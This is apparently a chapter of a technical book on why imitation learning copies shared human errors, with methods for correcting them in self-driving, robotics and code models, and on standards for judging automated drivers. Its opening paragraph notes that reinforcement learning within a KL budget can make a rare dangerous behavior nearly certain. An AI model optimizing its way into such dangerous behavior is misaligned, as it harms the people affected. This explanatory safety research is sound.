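Cohen's confidence in imitation is consistent with his warning about KL regularization. In the example with Δ = 20 bits, the ideal imitator may assign dangerous behavior a probability as low as one in a million after an unprecedented event. A system that only imitates would then almost never behave that way, but reinforcement learning maximizes reward within its KL budget and can make that behavior nearly certain.

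## Training and testing methods that do not rely on frequency

A model that accurately imitates people also copies the errors they share. To correct those errors, someone has to supply information that the frequencies do not contain. Each method in the table below generally needs more of this information than the method above it.

| Method | What people must supply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
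| Reweighting | A division of the data into behaviors | There is nothing to reweight, or bad examples gain weight |
| Selecting demonstrations | A standard for good behavior, or grounds to think most people are right | The chosen people share the habit |
| Collecting data in dangerous states | An expert or simulator that can show the way out | The expert can't recover, or the simulation is unrealistic |
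| Learning from bad examples | Recordings labeled as unsafe | Nobody labels the habit |
| Writing down a cost | A formula for harm, or examples of corrected errors | The formula leaves something out |

### Giving rare behavior more weight

The simplest remedy for an imbalanced dataset is to weight every behavior equally. With k behaviors, each gets a weight of 1/k instead of its share ρ of the records. Parekh and colleagues show that, for an average loss of L, the largest possible error on any behavior then falls from L/ρ to kL. In the earlier example, emergencies made up 0.03 percent of the records, and an average loss of 0.001 nats allowed an error of 3.3 nats on them. If the data contain two behaviors, ordinary driving and emergencies, and the reweighted loss is 0.001 nats, the error on emergencies is at most 0.002 nats. The safe action then has a probability of at least 99.8 percent.

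That guarantee covers only recorded emergencies. The crossing table has three records of a running child and none of a person lying on the road, and weighting the records cannot supply the missing example. Each of the three running-child records would also count about 3,400 times as much as an ordinary record, so a network could memorize them without learning much about running children in general.

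Reweighting states doesn't change habits either. Drivers held their speed in 80 percent of the records with a parked van, and a policy cloned from those records will hold speed at the same rate however heavily they are weighted. Changing the habit requires reweighting actions. For a cloned policy to go around from half of unstable approaches, each go-around would have to count about 32 times as much as each landing (388 landings ÷ 12 go-arounds). Nothing in the records supports choosing that weight, so someone has to decide that crews should go around more often.

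Automatic methods search for good weights during training. They set a target loss for each group of demonstrations, raise the weight of the group furthest above its target, retrain and repeat. One such method, Remix, takes its targets from a policy trained on the original data. When all the demonstrations were good, the simulated arm learned a scarce behavior, moving a slider, better with Remix than with a balanced dataset, but it got worse at opening a drawer.

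Adding poor demonstrations reversed the benefit. They made up a third of one dataset, but Remix gave them 53 percent of the weight. In a similar test, the arm's success rate fell significantly on four of the five behaviors. An algorithm that uses only losses may fail to distinguish a clumsy demonstration from an important behavior that the policy has not yet learned.

Parekh and colleagues propose a different target, the lowest loss that each group can reach under the most favorable weights. Their method gave the poor demonstrations only 6 percent of the weight and improved the robot arm's success at picking up blocks. The poor demonstrations received so little weight because even a policy tuned to them predicted them badly. A shared habit may be very easy to predict, so the method might not reduce its weight at all.

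Training loss is also an imperfect guide to how much accuracy a behavior needs. A robot can drop a ball into a large bin with a fairly inaccurate movement, but the same inaccuracy would make it miss a moving target. The researchers conclude that finding good weights ultimately requires testing the finished policy or getting human feedback on it.

### Choosing whom to copy

Engineers can also copy only people who behave well, instead of reweighting everyone's behavior. Tesla's reviewers looked for five-star driving, and Waymo's researchers call the driving they used "expert." *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used 30 million expert examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving from a fleet in San Francisco. These descriptions don't show whether the drivers came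 to a full stop at every stop sign.

Selecting demonstrators has to be strict to change a system that always takes the most probable action. Suppose the selected crews go around from 40 percent of unstable approaches, more than ten times the industry's rate. A greedy policy cloned from them would still always land, because it would go around only if the crews did so more than half the time.

Some filters don't require anyone to judge individual recordings. For *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) recorded 15 people with no robot experience controlling simulated and real robot arms through a phone app. Replacing a fifth of an expert's demonstrations with the novices' failed attempts cut a robot's success rate at closing a drawer from 100 percent to zero.

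Their filter, BED, gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and trains a policy to minimize

Σ wᵢ × (average squared error on demonstration i)

The weights must add up to a chosen share of the dataset, such as 80 percent. The optimal way to meet this condition is to give a weight near zero to the demonstrations that disagree most with the rest. The full version also compares the paths the robot took. After filtering, success at closing the drawer returned to 100 percent, and success at moving a spoon to a cup rose from 20 to 100 percent. Success in a simulated task with a can rose much less, from 59 to 67 percent.

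BED relies on the assumptions that correct demonstrations outnumber wrong ones and resemble each other more. Both are sensible for beginners using a robot arm, who fail in many different ways. Applied to the 400 unstable approaches, a filter that kept the most consistent 97 percent could discard exactly the 12 go-arounds, which are the correct demonstrations.

The study's own results show that disagreement with other demonstrations is a good sign of clumsiness but a poor sign of danger. In the can task, BED missed only 4 of the novices' 30 failed attempts, but 13 of 30 deliberate errors in which an expert skillfully did the wrong thing.

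Filtering can also remove useful data. Sojib and Begum note that inefficient but successful demonstrations in an older dataset made the resulting policy more robust, because the operators had strayed into more states and recovered from them.

### Asking an expert about the learner's mistakes

Careful drivers seldom get into trouble, so selecting them for the training data leaves even fewer examples of recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this shortage by collecting labels in the states that the learner itself reaches. Their method, *dataset aggregation* (DAgger), has four steps.

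1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions to keep the learner out of hopeless situations.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each recorded state.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2. After several rounds, keep the policy that performs best in fresh trials.

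If the learner drifts a meter to the right, the next dataset includes that position and the expert's correction. In the original tests with a kart-racing game, the learner stopped falling off the track after about 15 rounds, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations kept falling off even as more laps were added.

DAgger needs the expert to give good answers about situations she did not steer into, which is hard to do from a recording. It also lets a partly trained policy act, which is fine in a game but dangerous on a road. And although it changes which states appear in the data, it does not correct the expert's bad habits. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs will label rolling through as the right action when the learner reaches one. The imitator that asks for help, described earlier, does not correct the expert's habits either.

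### Creating the trouble artificially

Engineers can avoid both risks by altering recordings, as Pomerleau did when he shifted ALVINN's camera images. Bansal and colleagues found that even with 30 million examples, their purely imitative model sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. They altered whole recorded trajectories, moving the driven car at the midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction and turning it by up to 60 degrees. Software then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the altered point, to the original end.

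The researchers discarded paths that curved too sharply for a car to follow, but kept some that hit other vehicles or left the road, because the real recordings contained no collisions. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one to keep the model from learning to weave. They also hid the car's past movements in half the examples. Otherwise, the model might have stopped at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, which is the copying problem described earlier.

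This approach assumes that a smooth return to the original path is the right response. That is reasonable after a half-meter drift on a clear road, but if the recorded driver was speeding, the altered examples teach the model to return to speeding.

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) pushes a robot toward failure while a real operator is controlling it. Software repeatedly calculates which push would bring the robot closest to a failure, such as a collision, and adds a push of random strength in that direction to the operator's command. The recording includes the operator's command but not the push, so the policy learns the operator's corrections.

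In a simulated navigation task, stronger pushes produced safer but less efficient policies. With pushes of up to 20 percent of the robot's maximum turning rate, the policy collided on 19 percent of trips. With pushes of up to 60 percent, it collided on 7 percent, but a measure of inefficiency that included distance from the goal and control effort rose by about 6 percent on its safe trips. Random pushes did not improve safety, so the benefit depended on directing the pushes toward dangerous states.

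The researchers also had a person fly a small drone between obstacles. They tested each resulting policy five times in each of four layouts, two of which were new to it. The policy trained with ordinary cloning collided in 11 of its 20 flights, and the one trained with SAFE-GIL collided in none. With only 20 flights, the SAFE-GIL policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

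The method requires a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure, though the drone results suggest that the model can be rough. It also requires an operator who can recover from the pushes, and Ciftci and colleagues warn that beyond a certain strength the expert may not be able to. The method therefore can't be used on public roads for the emergencies that matter most, because that would mean steering a test driver toward a real child.

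### Generating rare scenes

Simulation removes that obstacle. Driving companies have developed *world models*, which generate sensor data of a scene and show how it changes as the car moves. These systems can add a child to an empty road, which ALVINN's method of shifting images could not do. Wayve, a British company, introduced GAIA-2 in 2025 partly to simulate rare and dangerous situations. In February 2026 Waymo described a world model that generates camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado.

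A generated scene supplies a situation but not the safe response to it, so someone still has to demonstrate or label that response, or write an objective from which the system can learn it. A world model may also be least reliable in emergencies, where engineers need it most, because it too learns largely from recordings that contain few of them. If generated children always hesitate at the kerb, the car may learn to rely on the hesitation. Engineers can check for this by reconstructing real near-misses and comparing the generated movements with the recorded ones.

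### Learning from labeled bad examples

Recognizing bad driving in a recording is often easier than specifying what good driving requires. Examples of bad behavior also accumulate without special effort, such as dashcam footage of accidents and users' reports of toxic chatbot answers. Several recent methods combine a few such examples with a much larger unlabeled collection of good and bad behavior.

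Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, treat the unlabeled data as a mixture. Let U be how often each action occurs in the unlabeled data, B how often it occurs in the labeled bad data, and α the bad share of the mixture. The good behavior is then

G = (U − αB) / (1 − α)

Nobody knows α, so the method uses the smallest value of U/B over all states and actions. This subtracts as much bad behavior as possible without making any frequency negative.

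Suppose drivers at a stop sign stop fully 30 percent of the time, roll through slowly 50 percent and roll through fast 20 percent. The result of training on recordings of these drivers depends heavily on which recordings someone labels as bad.

| Labeled bad examples | Full stop | Slow roll | Fast roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Fast rolls only | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Equal numbers of slow and fast rolls | 50% | 50% | 0% |
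| Five slow rolls for every two fast ones | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most encouraging result so far for habitual errors. Seven in ten drivers roll through the sign, and the method removes the habit completely, which a vote, a consistency filter or a greedy policy could not do. But if the labelers consider slow rolling normal, as in the second row, it becomes more common than before. In the third row, the labelers recognize both errors, but many slow rolls remain because the labelers' examples do not contain the errors in the same proportions as the traffic.

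In five simulated control tasks, SafeDICE generally produced safer policies than ordinary cloning and three other methods. Its advantage grew as the number of labeled bad examples fell from 50 to 5. The demonstrations came from computer policies trained either to respect a safety limit or to ignore it, so they fit the assumption of two distinct kinds of behavior better than human driving does, which varies more continuously.

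Another approach learns a cost for each action. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*, compare groups, or "bags," of recordings. They train a cost model to give a bag of bad recordings a higher average cost than a bag of unlabeled ones. Comparing single recordings would often mislead, because the unlabeled one might be just as bad. If a share g of the unlabeled recordings is good, a bag of K contains at least one good recording with probability

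1 − (1 − g)ᴷ

With g at 5 percent, this probability is 5 percent for a single recording and 99.9 percent for a bag of 128. The system then learns to imitate the unlabeled recordings, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost. With 50 labeled and 200 unlabeled recordings, its median safety result across six simulated tasks was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's. In one navigation task, an older method called T-REX was safer.

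*OSIL* (2026), the same researchers' next method, no longer divides recordings into good and bad. It also learns a cost by comparison, but then predicts the total future cost of an action and adds this prediction to the cloning loss. The policy can therefore learn to avoid an action that causes trouble only several steps later. On data with many degrees of danger, SafeDICE did little better than ordinary cloning in most tasks, while OSIL's average result was nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative's. That ratio is measured on a scale where zero is the cost reached by a policy trained with the true costs, so it is not the factor by which violations fell.

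A model can learn penalties by comparing bad recordings with ordinary ones only if the two differ. If drivers speed in 43 percent of both the unlabeled clips and the clips labeled as bad, the comparison gives the model no reason to penalize speeding. Accident footage would reveal the danger of speeding only if speeding were more common in it than in ordinary traffic.

OSIL outperformed the alternatives in one task even when a fifth of its bad examples were mislabeled. It became less safe with fewer bad examples, and in another test, where the bad examples also showed poor task performance, neither OSIL nor the alternatives learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a system may not learn to avoid dangers missing from the bad examples, and that the labels can pass on human biases.

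### Adding an explicit cost to imitation

If engineers can write a danger down as a formula, they don't need examples of it. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to ChauffeurNet for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users. The penalty adds up the predicted probability that the car will be at each pixel of an overhead map that another road user occupies. A child covers far fewer pixels than a truck, so the penalty for driving into the child is smaller. The penalty still teaches the model to avoid both, but it is a poor measure of harm if the car can't avoid both.

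Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. They maximized

expected reward + λ × average log π(a|s) over the recorded actions

The second term is ordinary cloning, weighted by λ. The reward has two parts, both measured in meters. The car loses reward when it comes within 1 meter of another vehicle and when it comes within 1 meter of the edge of the road. It learns everything else about good driving from the recordings.

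A single state with two actions shows how the terms interact. Suppose λ is 1, people slow down beside the parked van 20 percent of the time, and holding speed carries an extra penalty of c. If we ignore a further term that rewards varied actions, the best policy slows down 20 percent of the time when c is 0, 45 percent when c is 1 and 92 percent when c is 10. In a state with no recordings, the cloning term disappears and the policy depends on the reward. The combined method therefore matches human behavior most closely where there are many examples and no known penalty.

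To find difficult scenes, the researchers used a model that predicts whether Waymo's planning software would have a collision or near-miss. They counted a failure when the car hit something or left the road during a ten-second clip. On the hardest 1 percent of scenes, the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone, so more than half of the failures may have remained. The abstract also reports that imitation did well in easy scenes, so the reward helped most where examples were scarce.

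Training only on the hardest 1 percent of scenes made the cloned policy perform much worse than training on all scenes did, while the combined method remained robust. Replacing common examples with rare ones is risky because a collection of difficult scenes can lack the ordinary driving that an imitator also has to learn.

The reward helps much more with situations missing from the human data than with habits that drivers share. It does not penalize rolling through an empty junction or driving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone if the car stays at least a meter from other vehicles and the edge of the road, so the car would keep learning both habits from people.

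The simulation also has a serious limitation, because other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. The simulation can therefore penalize the caution that the method is meant to teach. The researchers kept clips short and used the cloning term to keep the car close to the recording. This reduces the problem but also limits how differently from the recorded driver the car can learn to drive.

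### Teaching code models with corrected errors

A developer's repair can show which parts of a program are unsafe. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which collects pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs from public code. During fine-tuning, it uses only the parts that the repair changed. The loss is −log P for a token in the repaired version and −log(1 − P) for one in the vulnerable version, where P is the probability the model assigns to the token.

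Suppose a model gives an unsafe line a probability of 70 percent because most programmers write it that way. If the line is treated as a single token, its loss is 1.20, and lowering the probability to 10 percent reduces the loss to 0.11. Ordinary cloning would instead raise the probability. SafeCoder mixes this training with normal instructions and answers to keep the model useful, and it improved security by about 30 percent with little loss of general ability. Mixing a few safety examples into a chat model's training is similar, but SafeCoder also penalizes the unsafe answer directly.

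The method depends on developers having noticed and fixed an error. If everyone considers a flaw normal, there is no fix to learn from, and existing fixes can be wrong or incomplete. Running attacks against the finished program is a useful independent check, because an attack's success doesn't depend on how many programmers would have approved the code.

### Which driver should a car have to match?

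Tests also need a standard other than similarity to human driving, because a similarity score rewards the same habits that the model copied in training. Ratings such as Waymo's Rater Feedback Score depend on what the raters consider acceptable. Collision rates don't depend on similarity or raters' opinions, but developers still have to choose whose collision rate to use for comparison.

Comparing a self-driving car with the average driver sets a fairly low standard. Suppose attentive drivers cover 90 percent of all miles and have one collision per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10 percent and have ten per million. The average is 1.9. A self-driving car with 1.14 collisions per million miles would have 40 percent fewer than the average driver, but 14 percent more than an attentive one.

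Whether that system improves safety depends on which drivers it replaces. If it took over all driving, collisions would fall by 40 percent, and delaying it to reach a higher standard would lead to more deaths. If mostly attentive drivers bought it, collisions could rise. The average is reasonable for estimating the effect on a whole country's roads, but it is of little use to a careful driver deciding whether to let the system drive.

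UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets a higher standard. Systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation's guidance describes a simulated "competent and careful" driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

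If the other car is 20 meters per second (45 mph) slower, the driver in this model needs a gap of about 55 meters to avoid hitting it. A driver who first spends two seconds looking at a phone needs about 95 meters. A collision with a starting gap of 70 meters would therefore count as preventable, even if many real drivers would have crashed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same phrase. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and to make roads safer overall. When the government proposed this standard in 2022, it explained that the average driver would be a lower standard, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. In 2025 it asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The Act leaves important details to the principles,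 such as whether a careful and competent driver ever exceeds the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

Waymo's NIEON (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict) model is a more demanding reference, since no real driver is that attentive all the time. It estimates when such a driver would react based on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, so it predicts a faster response to a sudden swerve than to a gradual drift.

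In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of real fatal crashes in which its system or NIEON, a model of an always attentive driver, replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's error. NIEON prevented 62.5 percent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. Waymo's system prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent. Outperforming an always attentive driver is a stronger result than outperforming an average one. But the study covered a small set of crashes from one part of Arizona, so the difference in prevented collisions is only one or two crashes. Waymo also built both its system and NIEON.

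Comparing a car with either reference driver mainly tests how well it reacts once a conflict has begun, but much of careful driving happens earlier. A car that passes a parked van at 30 mph could match the reference driver's braking exactly and still hit a child who runs out, while a driver who passes at 15 mph may never need a fast reaction. A test of careful driving therefore also has to check how fast the car approaches the van, including on the many passes when nobody runs out.
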